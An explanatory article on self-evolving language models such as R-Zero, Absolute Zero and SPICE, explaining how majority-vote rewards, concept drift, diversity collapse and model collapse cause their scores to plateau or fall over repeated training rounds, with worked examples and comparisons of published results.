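# Why language models that train on their own output plateau or get worse: drift, loss of diversity and mis-evolution

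## What is a self-evolving language model, and what makes one unguided?

A self-evolving language model improves over repeated rounds by training on questions, answers and grades it produced itself. Most other training for reasoning still relies on people to write the problems or supply the right answers, which is slow and expensive. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds that relying on human-made tasks may hold back systems that could otherwise surpass human ability.

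A self-evolving loop is unguided when nothing from outside corrects it, which means it has no human examples, no documents and no independent check on its answers. Few loops lack all three, so "unguided" describes one end of a range. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, observe that loops near that end often plateau quickly and may get worse as training continues.

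### From board games to self-written questions

The idea comes from games. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Its opponent improved exactly as fast as it did, and the rules of the game determined who won. A language model can easily act as its own opponent, but it has no comparable rules to determine whether an answer to an arbitrary question is right.

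Researchers developed self-training for language models in steps, each relying on less outside help. *GeoX* (2026) credits STaR, a method from 2022, with introducing learning from one's own outputs. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) classes STaR among the methods that start from tasks with known answers. People provided the questions and solutions, and the model provided the reasoning in between. Self-rewarding models, from 2024, did not need known answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes these models as judging their own outputs and training on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers. Their questions still came from an outside collection. In 2025, two systems, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, removed the need for outside questions as well. *LongZero* (2026) traces the same history, starting from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor.

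### Probabilities, rewards and some measures

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9, while thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.1. To produce an answer, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make an answer with probability 0.36. Because the draws are random, asking the same question ten times can produce several different answers, and the methods described here depend on this variation.

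In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update makes the tokens of the higher-reward answers more probable and those of the others less probable. The update does not check whether the rewards were deserved. R-Zero and many related methods use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of four answers earn 1 and two earn 0, the first pair get a score of +1 and the second pair −1. If all four earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

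Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over every probability p. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. If one answer has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. The model then gives the same answer nearly every time, which is fine if that answer is right.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose a model was split 50–50 between two answers and after training is split 90–10. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. The order matters, because the divergence of the old distribution from the new is about 0.74 bits. Training methods often include a small penalty proportional to the divergence, to stop the model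 from moving too far at once. In the formula that Huang and colleagues print, the penalty compares the updated model with the model just before the update. Taken literally, that limits each step but not the total distance over many steps.

The last two measures are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A model that gets a question right one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of about 83%, because the chance that all eight tries fail is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Models with the same average pass@1 over many questions can differ on pass@k. Suppose one model has an even chance on every question, while another always solves half the questions and never solves the other half. Both average 50% on pass@1, but on pass@8 the first averages above 99% while the second stays at 50%.

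### One round of R-Zero

R-Zero makes two copies of one pretrained model. One copy, the Challenger (called the proposer or questioner in other papers), writes questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. The two take turns training, with one frozen while the other trains.

The Challenger first writes a new problem, under instructions to act as an expert setter of competition mathematics and make the problem hard enough that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve it. The frozen Solver then answers the problem ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, which the loop treats as correct. The Challenger is also instructed to give a final answer, but the loop does not use that answer to set the label.

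The share of the Solver's answers that match the pseudo-label, p, determines the Challenger's reward:

reward = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The Challenger's reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree. With eight samples, the number Yu and colleagues use in their own version of the loop, p is 1/2 if four answers agree, and the reward is 1. If seven agree, p is 7/8, which is 3/8 away from one half, and the reward is 0.25. If all eight agree, the reward is 0. The formula is symmetrical, so the reward is 0.75 whether three answers agree or five do.

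The rule also penalizes bad formatting and repetition. Output in the wrong format gets 0. To penalize repetition, the software compares all the questions in a batch by BLEU, a score of how many word sequences two texts share, and groups the similar ones. Each question then loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, a question with 31 near-copies loses 32/128, or 0.25.

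One reason to aim for one half is that GRPO makes no update on a question that the Solver always or never gets rewarded for. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier theory, under which the KL divergence between the current Solver and an ideal one is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the chance of earning the reward and β is a constant of the training method. The numerator peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and drops to about 0.11 when p is 7/8. Mid-range questions therefore have the highest guaranteed room for improvement, though improvement here means getting better at earning the reward.

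After five training steps, the Challenger freezes and writes 8,000 candidate questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and the loop keeps a question only if between three and seven of the answers match the majority. The upper limit removes easy questions, while the lower limit removes hard ones and some broken ones, because widely scattered answers often indicate an ambiguous or ill-posed question. The Solver then trains for fifteen steps on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other. The next round starts with the improved Solver as the Challenger's new target.

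### Agreement is not correctness

Huang and colleagues call p the Solver's "empirical accuracy", which can mislead because p is calculated without the true answer. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12, and the Solver answers 10 in six of its ten attempts and 12 in the other four. The pseudo-label is 10, so p is 60%, although the Solver was right 40% of the time. The Challenger earns a reward of 0.8 for a suitably difficult question, and the question passes the filter. In the next phase, the Solver earns a reward each time it answers 10 and nothing when it answers 12.

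Majority voting can still be useful for training. *TTRL* (2025) tested a related method that trains a model by majority vote on existing questions with the answers withheld, and found results close to those of training on the true answers. Voting fails mainly on hard questions. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex reasoning tasks the most frequent answer may reflect a systematic error, in which case the vote discards correct answers that appear less often.

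Drawing more samples helps with only part of this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority vote into chance and bias. With only eight or ten samples, the most common answer may differ by chance from the one the model favours overall, and more samples reduce this error. Bias occurs when the answer the model favours overall is itself wrong, in which case more samples make the vote more likely to select that wrong answer. Wang and colleagues note that this bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

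### Degrees of guidance

What a loop takes from outside therefore matters a good deal, and papers' own labels are a poor guide to it. The usual label is "zero data", which Absolute Zero, R-Zero and J-Zero all use, but its meaning differs among them.

R-Zero is at the unguided end of the range. It uses no outside questions, answers or documents, and the only check on its output is a vote among the Solver's answers. People still chose its subject, wrote its instructions and set its filters, and its base model had already learned from human text.

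Loops at the next level up, such as TTRL, receive outside questions without the answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) defines a "closed loop" in the same way, as a method that has a base model and a set of unlabelled questions and must get every solution, reward and piece of feedback from the model. Outside questions keep the subject matter from wandering, but they don't correct wrong answers.

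Outside documents can provide a further safeguard. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a system from Meta, the Challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. One model plays both roles, but the Solver, called the Reasoner in the paper, has to answer without seeing the passage, so the Challenger has knowledge that the Solver lacks. The Challenger's reward also peaks when the Solver succeeds half the time, where success means matching the answer from the document. The safeguard is limited because the model still reads the passage and extracts the answer itself, and it can misread. *WIST* follows a similar plan but gathers its evidence from the open web instead of a collection prepared in advance.

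*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an external verifier, a checker that is independent of the model. A single model writes and solves small programming puzzles, each built from a program, an input and an output. The Solver may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples of both. Python runs the code to check the answer. The loop began from one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say that the model could have started without it. Unlike in R-Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 minus the Solver's success rate, or 0 if the Solver always or never succeeds. A puzzle solved once in eight tries earns 0.875, while one solved four times in eight earns 0.5. This strong preference for hard puzzles is safer than it would be in R-Zero, because Python's answer stays right however hard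 the puzzle gets. However, the model can practise only tasks that a program can check.

Yu and colleagues' R-Few adds a small set of human examples to R-Zero's loop. These "anchor" questions and answers guide the Challenger and become part of the Solver's training data.

| Outside input | Example | Where questions come from | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | R-Zero | The model | Majority vote |
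| Questions only | TTRL | An existing set without answers | Majority vote |
| Documents | SPICE | The model, from a passage | The answer the model took from the passage |
| External verifier | Absolute Zero | The model | Running the code |
| Human examples | R-Few | The model and a human set | Majority vote, or the human answer where there is one |

The rows are only roughly in order. R-Few has human examples and Absolute Zero does not, but R-Few labels its self-written questions by vote, so its check on those questions is weaker than Absolute Zero's. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides methods more simply, by the source of the reward alone. It calls a reward intrinsic if it comes from the model's own confidence or from agreement among its samples, and external if it comes from data or from a checking procedure. It places R-Zero with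 the intrinsic methods, under majority voting.

J-Zero fits the label "zero data" only loosely. It writes its own tasks, but a third role, the Judge, scores the answers, and the Judge starts as a reward model, a separate model that others had already trained to rate responses. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) define a self-evolving loop more strictly, as one with no outside labelled data, teacher or reward model, in which the same underlying model proposes, solves and verifies. If a stronger model sets and marks the work for a weaker one, they call it distillation. By their definition, J-Zero would not count as self-evolving at the start, because its Judge begins as an outside reward model.

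### Concept drift, diversity collapse and mis-evolution

Yu and colleagues name three problems in unguided loops. Concept drift, as they use the term, begins when a model with no outside correction reinforces its own biases. Over repeated rounds, the feedback amplifies false associations and skewed patterns of reasoning, and the model moves away from what is factually correct or even meaningful. The question with the answer 12 is a small example if the round makes the Solver more confident in 10.

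Drift has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, where concept drift is a change in the data that a deployed model receives. A spam filter trained on one year's messages does worse a few years later because spammers have changed their methods. In a self-evolving loop, the model changes while the facts stay the same. The usual remedies for concept drift, such as retraining on recent data, don't work when the recent data is the model's own output.

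Diversity collapse is a narrowing of the range of questions a model writes. Yu and colleagues attribute it to the fixed store of knowledge the questions draw on. They say the Challenger drifts toward familiar, low-entropy questions and the Solver runs out of new things to practise. Other researchers also use the term for a loss of variety in the answers. Liu and colleagues, writing about SPICE, give a similar pair of causes. The first is "hallucination amplification", in which factual errors in self-made questions and answers compound. The second is "information symmetry", in which the writer and the solver of a question know the same things. Liu and colleagues blame this symmetry for simpler and more repetitive questions.

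Yu and colleagues' training curves bear directly on diversity collapse, but they are at best indirect evidence for concept drift. The curves track the diversity, length and difficulty of the questions, and none of these measures distance from the truth.

Yu and colleagues' abstract lists a third term, mis-evolution, alongside the other two, but they do not define it separately. Read plainly, it means self-driven change in an unwanted direction, which would also cover the other two. A separate line of research uses "misevolution" more narrowly, for changes that include the loss of safe behaviour. Yu and colleagues' benchmarks test mathematics and general reasoning, and do not measure that loss.

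## What happens to performance over many rounds?

In published runs of Challenger–Solver training, most of the improvement usually comes in the first round. Later rounds add little, and in the longest runs, scores ended below their best. The timing and size of the decline vary considerably between models and research groups.

### R-Zero's own results

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for three rounds on four base models. Two came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The other two, called OctoThinker, are derived from Meta's Llama. The researchers tested the models on seven sets of math problems, ranging from grade-school word problems to the AIME, an American competition exam on which small models get few answers right. The table gives the average percentage correct.

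| Base model | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

All four averages rose in every round, but the Qwen gains came mostly at the start. The 4B Qwen model gained 5.48 points in round 1, then 0.38 and 0.63. OctoThinker-3B was the exception, gaining 1.12 points in both round 1 and round 3.

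Some of the initial gain did not depend on training the Challenger. Huang and colleagues also trained Solvers on questions from a Challenger that was still the base model. The 8B Solver reached 51.87, which gave it about half of its three-round gain, and the 4B Solver reached 44.36, which gave it about a quarter.

The 4B model's score first fell in round 4, from 49.12 to 46.52, erasing about 40% of its gain (the round 3 score differs slightly between the main table and the later analysis). A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger model can delay the decline but does not prevent it. When they used one model for both roles, it scored lower in every round after the first. Its four scores were 47.31, 46.95, 45.57 and 43.89, the last about a point above the untrained model.

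These averages don't show how much the scores on individual tests changed. Over three rounds, the 4B model's score on the AMC, an easier competition, rose from 45.70 to 57.27. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 6.15 to 9.17 in round 1 and then fell to 4.27, below where it started.

The timing of the peak also depends on the test. On R-Zero's project page, Huang and colleagues report the 4B model's scores on three tests that go beyond mathematics. Its score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, peaked in round 1. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, its score peaked at 53.75 in round 2 and fell to 51.53 in round 3. On BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning puzzles, its score was still rising in round 3. The model's overall average, which combines these three scores with the mathematics average, peaked at 34.92 in round 2 and fell to 34.64 in round 3, even though its mathematics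 score was still rising. The 8B model's overall average rose in all three rounds.

### Slowing, plateau and decline

Papers on self-evolution often use phrases such as "plateaus or degrades", which don't distinguish between three different outcomes. Gains are slowing if each round still helps, but by less than the one before. Performance has plateaued if further rounds make no difference beyond chance, which takes several flat rounds to establish. It is declining if the score falls below an earlier peak by more than chance would explain. More training during a plateau wastes computing time without lowering the score, but more training during a decline makes the model worse, and the best version is lost unless a copy was saved.

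To tell these apart, we need to know how much scores vary by chance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained every model in their main comparison five times, and the standard deviation of the mathematics average was at most 0.4 points. That is only a rough guide to other people's runs, but it suggests that the R-Zero 4B model's gain of 0.38 points in round 2 could be chance, while its loss of 2.6 in round 4 is very unlikely to be. On this reading, R-Zero's gains slowed and its scores then fell, with no flat stretch long enough to call a plateau.

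### Five rounds and fifteen

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) extended R-Zero to five rounds on the two Qwen models. The 4B model fell from 49.1 after round 3 to 42.9 after round 5, almost back to the untrained model's 42.58. The 8B model declined much less, ending at 53.1, about 1.6 points below its round 3 score and nearly 4 above its starting point. Li and colleagues describe R-Zero as "trending back toward base-model performance", which is fair for the 4B model but exaggerates the 8B model's decline.

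R-Diverse, their variant of the loop, penalizes questions that resemble earlier ones. It improved throughout the five rounds and took the 4B model to 52.59. But when Wang and colleagues later ran R-Diverse and five other methods for fifteen rounds on Qwen3-4B, all six finished well below their peak accuracy on competition problems from the MATH collection.

| Method | Best score | Round of best score | Score after round 15 | Points lost |
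|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla loop | 42.99 | 4 | 28.93 | 14.06 |
| STaR | 45.43 | 9 | 36.37 | 9.06 |
| SPIN | 47.55 | 7 | 37.41 | 10.14 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27 | 9 | 41.58 | 6.69 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 | 9 | 44.32 | 4.42 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 | 8 | 45.47 | 4.44 |

SPIN is a self-play method from 2024. The "vanilla" loop is a simplified one that Wang and colleagues built themselves. They introduce the run as R-Zero, but in their technical details they describe a loop that lacks R-Zero's question filter and shaped rewards, and that grades answers against the correct ones instead of a majority vote. This loop peaked at round 4, while R-Zero itself peaked at round 9 and afterward lost about a third as much as the vanilla loop did.

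The vanilla loop's accuracy began to decline before round 9, the starting point Wang and colleagues give. It was 41.58 after round 2, 42.30 after round 3 and 42.99 after round 4, but by round 8 it had fallen nearly five points to 38.28, which is hard to call a plateau. The other runs came closer to a plateau. STaR gained only 0.56 points between rounds 6 and 9, and R-Zero scored 47.86, 48.74 and 48.62 in rounds 8, 9 and 10 before its later fall.

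Picking the best round afterwards makes any later fall look bigger, because the highest of fifteen noisy scores is partly luck. The effect is small here. When Wang and colleagues stopped each run after its accuracy on held-out problems had failed to improve for two rounds, the average score was 47.01, compared with 47.15 for the best rounds picked afterwards. Both are about 8 points above the average of 39.01 after round 15.

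It is less clear whether any of the six ended up worse than the untrained model. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, untrained Qwen3-4B scores 67.96 on MATH problems, far above every figure in the fifteen-round runs. The two sets of scores were evidently measured differently, so that starting score can't be compared with the scores from the rounds. The rounds can still be compared with each other, and the vanilla loop finished more than twelve points below its own round 2 result.

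It is fairly well supported that R-Zero eventually declines, but studies disagree about when. The 4B model was falling by round 4 in Huang and colleagues' run and had lost all its gains by round 5 in the run that Li and colleagues report, yet Wang and colleagues found it still improving up to round 9. Wang and colleagues' use of a single test does not obviously explain the difference, because Huang and colleagues' scores on MATH alone had stopped rising by round 3.

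### Search and satellite images

There is less evidence on other kinds of loop. Li and colleagues cite Language Self-Play, a 2025 method from Kuba and colleagues for training without data, as one of several methods whose early gains level off or reverse within a few rounds. They give no scores for it.

*Dr. Zero* trains a model to answer factual questions using a search engine, which the question-writer can also use. The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and continuing past the second round affected the two sizes differently. The final models averaged 32.6% and 37.2% over seven sets of questions, compared with 13.4% and 18.1% for the same models without training or search. Most of that difference comes from search, since untrained models given retrieved passages scored 27.0% and 30.4%. That leaves roughly six or seven points for self-training and learning to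 search in several steps.

*RemoteZero* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of steady improvement. The model is asked to draw a box around the part of an aerial image that meets some practical need, such as a landing place for an emergency evacuation. The box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true region is at least half the total area the two cover. In each round, a frozen copy of the previous round's model judges whether the contents of the box fit the request, and that judgement becomes the reward.

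Over six rounds, accuracy on the test images rose from 63.19% to 71.29% and never fell. Most of the gain came early, and the sixth round added only 0.52 points on the test images and 0.18 on a separate validation set. Yao and colleagues call this saturation. Improvement was certainly slowing, and perhaps starting to plateau, but they ran no further rounds. In Wang and colleagues' run, R-Zero didn't peak until round nine, so six rounds without a decline is not much evidence that none would come.

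RemoteZero is also a different sort of loop, one that receives outside questions without answers. Its requests come from an existing dataset, so there is no Challenger to train. A separate model served as the judge for the initial training, before the self-judging rounds began.

Yao and colleagues attribute the plateau mainly to the limited supply of requests. To test this, they started with a sample from the dataset and doubled the accumulated training data at each new version of the model. Accuracy kept rising substantially in the later versions. This supports their explanation somewhat indirectly. It shows that a loop can keep improving when its data keeps growing, but the added requests came from the same dataset, and the researchers did not test whether new data would restart the stalled sixth-round model.

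### What makes the runs hard to compare

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models of one family. Yu and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for their main experiments, and Huang and colleagues used them for half of theirs. Wang and colleagues also tested two other settings over fifteen rounds. Llama-3.1-8B peaked on MATH at 45.16 in round 5 and ended at 37.84, while Qwen3-4B peaked on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, at 59.10 in round 6 and ended at 51.70. The rise and fall therefore also occurs outside Qwen and outside mathematics. But none of the models in these runs has more than about 8 billion parameters. Within that range, larger models tend to improve for more rounds before declining, but these results don't show how many rounds a model a hundred times larger would improve for.

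The amount of training in a round also varies. R-Zero trained its Solver for 15 steps a round, or 45 steps over the whole three-round experiment, and Li and colleagues kept the same round length. In Wang and colleagues' own setup, a round is one full pass over the data the loop has just produced, at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times that of Huang and colleagues. RemoteZero's standard setting is ten passes over its training data. Round 4 of one loop may therefore change a model much more than round 4 of another. This may partly explain the disagreement about when R-Zero peaks, although Wang and colleagues say they used R-Zero's official code.

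There are also fewer independent measurements than papers. Li and colleagues' scores for R-Zero after three rounds match those on the project page to the second decimal place on every test, so they almost certainly copied those scores and measured only rounds 4 and 5 themselves. Small differences between scores are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues give what appears to be the same three-round 4B model a score of 4.27 on the 2025 AIME in one table and 9.6 in another. That difference alone moves the seven-test average by about 0.8 points, twice the gain from round 1 to round 2. The early improvement is better supported, since Wang and colleagues' averages for R-Zero over five training runs, 48.94 for the 4B model and 54.65 for the 8B, are close to the original results.

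Some of that improvement may not come from better reasoning. A base model has learned to continue text, so it often fails to put its answer where the marking software can find it. A little training of almost any kind can fix that. R-Zero's results on MMLU-Pro suggest that this happened. On the project page, the untrained 4B model scores 37.38 and the model trained for three rounds scores 51.53, a gain of about 14 points. Training on questions from the untrained Challenger was enough to gain 10 of those points, while the score on BBEH fell slightly. In the revised paper, Huang and colleagues report 50.58 for the same untrained model and 55.47 for the trained one, a gain of about 5 points. The untrained model had not changed, so its extra 13 points must come from how the test was run or marked. Li and colleagues still use a starting score of about 37, as do Wang and colleagues.

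A one-off gain from learning the answer format would exaggerate both the first round's improvement and the slowdown after it. If the untrained 4B model's mathematics score of 42.58 is too low because it hadn't yet learned the format, then a model that has fallen back to 42.9 after five rounds, but still formats its answers correctly, is worse at mathematics than it was before training.

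## What happens when a model learns from its own text with no reward at all?

Part of the decline in these runs may come simply from a model learning from its own output, regardless of questions, votes or rewards. In the simplest loop of this kind, a model produces a batch of text, and a new model is trained only to imitate that text, without any grading. The new model then produces the next batch. Papers on this loop call each cycle a generation.

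Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the result model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. They name three sources of error that build up over the generations: samples are finite, which causes errors even for a perfect learner; the model may be too simple to represent the data; and the training procedure is imperfect.

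### Rare cases disappear first

If a rare word occurs once in a text of 10,000 words, a model that copies the word frequencies exactly gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the model then writes 10,000 words, the chance that the rare word never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, the next model, trained only on this text, gives the word a probability of zero, and no later generation can produce it. If the word instead appears two or three times, it is less likely to disappear in the next generation, but it can still disappear later. After enough generations, only one word remains, and each word's chance of being that word equals its share of the original text.

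Words can take a very long time to disappear when models train repeatedly on their own text. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) calculated that a word with λ occurrences in the original text has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. A word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations, while for a word that occurred ten times the minimum is about 10%. The formula is for a model that learns only how often each word occurs, but it also fitted their experiments with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it.

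In a neural language model, a lost word could in principle return, because the model gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, the software often draws only from the most probable tokens and gives the rest zero probability.

### The Gaussian example

The same process is easier to calculate for a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Each new curve is fitted to n samples drawn from the previous one. The new mean is the average of the samples, and the new variance is their average squared distance from that mean. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, the curve that makes the samples most probable.

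The new variance tends to be slightly too small, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The expected variance after one generation is (1 − 1/n) times the old one, so after k generations it is:

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^k × original variance

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation. About 37% remains after 100 generations, and less than 1% after 500.

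Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the expected variance constant, but Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and multiplying by such factors repeatedly tends to shrink it. For example, a quantity that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of its starting value. A few runs with very large variances keep the average constant while the variance shrinks in a typical run. With n = 100, the median run retains about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

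The mean also drifts, because each sample average differs slightly from the mean of the distribution it was drawn from. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the fitted curve and the original data grows without limit. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows, however, that the distance settles at a finite value in almost every run. It also shows that the variance stays above zero only if the number of samples per generation grows faster than linearly.

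These calculations suggest that sampling noise alone is too slow to explain a broad decline within ten rounds of a self-evolving loop. R-Zero's Challenger writes 8,000 questions a round. With 8,000 samples per generation, a Gaussian would lose less than 0.2% of its expected variance in fifteen generations, whereas R-Zero peaked somewhere between its third and ninth rounds. A language model is far more complicated than a Gaussian, however, and can lose a rare skill or phrase in a single round.

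### Early experiments with language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model. They first trained it on Wikipedia articles. The trained model then read each block of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64, and the next generation was trained on that output. They measured each model's perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34, and training on generated text then raised it by 20 to 28 points. When each generation's training included a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

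In one example, a prompt about medieval church towers led the first model to write about church architecture. By the ninth generation, the same prompt produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

The researchers in this experiment generated the text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. This favoured typical text from the start, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of sampling noise. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, has a similar effect. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) proved in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that, in their model of the loop, low-temperature sampling almost always ends with one output dominating the data.

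Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, updated GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after each passage it wrote. In the run whose output they print, the model was repeating nearly the same sentence by the 100th update, and they stopped it at the 133rd. Repetition began sooner with higher learning rates and in larger models (the sizes ranged from about 100 million to 1.5 billion parameters). In the R-Zero runs, by contrast, larger models declined later. The model's error on its own text fell almost to zero while its error on real text rose, so monitoring only the self-generated text would have shown steady improvement.

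Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, used a dataset of 10,000 logical expressions whose correctness a computer could check. All of them evaluate to true, such as "not (True and False)". In each of 50 generations, they trained a small model with about 10.6 million parameters from scratch. They measured diversity as the number of tokens that would have to change to turn one expression into another, averaged over pairs and adjusted for length. They varied how they built each new training set.

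| Training set for the next generation | Diversity lost after 50 generations |
|---|---|
| Only the latest generated expressions | All of it, by generation 39 |
| 90% of the previous set and 10% new output | 68% |
| Equal parts of the original data and every generation's output | 30% |
| All earlier data plus new output, with 0% or 1% of the addition fresh | About 36% |
| All earlier data plus new output, with 10% of the addition fresh | 22% |
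| All earlier data plus new output, with 25% of the addition fresh | About 11% |

Adding more fresh data, newly drawn from the original source, slowed the loss of diversity but never stopped it within 50 generations. Briesch and colleagues expect every version to reach zero diversity eventually, but that is an extrapolation, and most of the results come from a single run per setting.

Briesch and colleagues also found that correctness rose while diversity fell. The share of true expressions dropped by about 20% in the first generation and then recovered. With only generated data, every expression was true by generation 6. A further experiment showed that this apparent self-improvement had little to do with truth, because the loop amplified whichever type of expression was already ahead. When they started from expressions that were all false, the loop moved toward producing only false ones.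 When they started from an even mixture and ran the loop five times, one run quickly became all true, another quickly became all false, one shifted slowly toward true, and two stayed balanced.

In the loop with only generated data, diversity fell steeply from the start, but the number of different expressions held steady until about generation 10. Counting distinct outputs would therefore have missed the early decline. By generation 21, fewer than ten different expressions remained.

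### Replacing old data or adding to it

The Gaussian calculation and Shumailov and colleagues' proofs assume that each generation discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that in practice data accumulates, since old web pages remain when new ones appear. They found that models do not collapse when they train on the original data plus all the data generated so far.

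Accumulation works because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. If the batches are equal in size, the second makes up half the pool, the third a third and the fourth a quarter. Each batch adds variance to the estimated mean in proportion to the square of its share, and the sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ... never reaches 1. Under replacement, every batch counts in full, so the total variance has no such limit.

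Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, calculate how far a model of Gaussian data can drift when synthetic samples are added to the existing data. If the first fit uses n real samples and all later samples are synthetic, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true value. With n = 100, it stays at or above 98%, whereas it falls to 37% after 100 generations if each generation's data replaces the last. The expected squared error in the mean never exceeds twice its initial value, but it doesn't shrink either, because the synthetic samples add no information about the real distribution.

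Adding any fixed share of fresh real data in every generation eventually lets the fit approach the truth, even if nobody can tell which samples are real. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, the rate drops sharply. Halving the mean squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10^15 times as much at 99%, where the guarantee has little practical value.

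These results seem to conflict with those of Briesch and colleagues, whose models kept losing diversity even when nothing was discarded. Their sampling temperature of 0.8 may explain some of the difference, because it makes each generation's output less varied than the model's own distribution, while the Gaussian theory assumes that samples come from that distribution unchanged. Fifty generations may also be too few to show whether the loss would have levelled off.

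Some of the dispute is about definitions. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) identifies eight different meanings of "model collapse". A model that loses a third of its diversity and then stays there has collapsed if the term means losing rare cases, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

Self-evolving loops are often closer to replacing old data than accumulating it. For example, R-Zero's Solver trains on a new set of questions each round. But the same model is trained throughout, so its parameters retain much of what it learned earlier, which may protect it in a way the Gaussian example leaves out.

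### One data point from outside

A much smaller amount of outside data can sometimes be enough to prevent collapse. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025) studies exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. It shows that maximum-likelihood training on purely self-generated data leads to collapse, and that adding a single outside data point in each generation can prevent it, even when the number of self-generated points is enormous. A revised version, with Di Sarra as an additional author, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026.

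One example is the Ising model, a physics model in which each of a set of "spins" points up or down. When the spins do not influence each other, a closed loop ends with every spin up or every spin down. If 60% of the spins in the starting data point up, the chance of ending all up is 60%. In a simulation with 10 spins and 50 self-generated samples per generation, adding one outside sample to each generation prevented this outcome over ten million generations.

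One outside data point can matter among many self-generated ones because it pulls the model toward its source every time. The self-generated data, on average, reproduces the current model exactly, so it only adds random noise. With M self-generated points, the strength of the pull and the variance of the noise are both proportional to 1/M, so adding more self-generated data shrinks both by the same factor.

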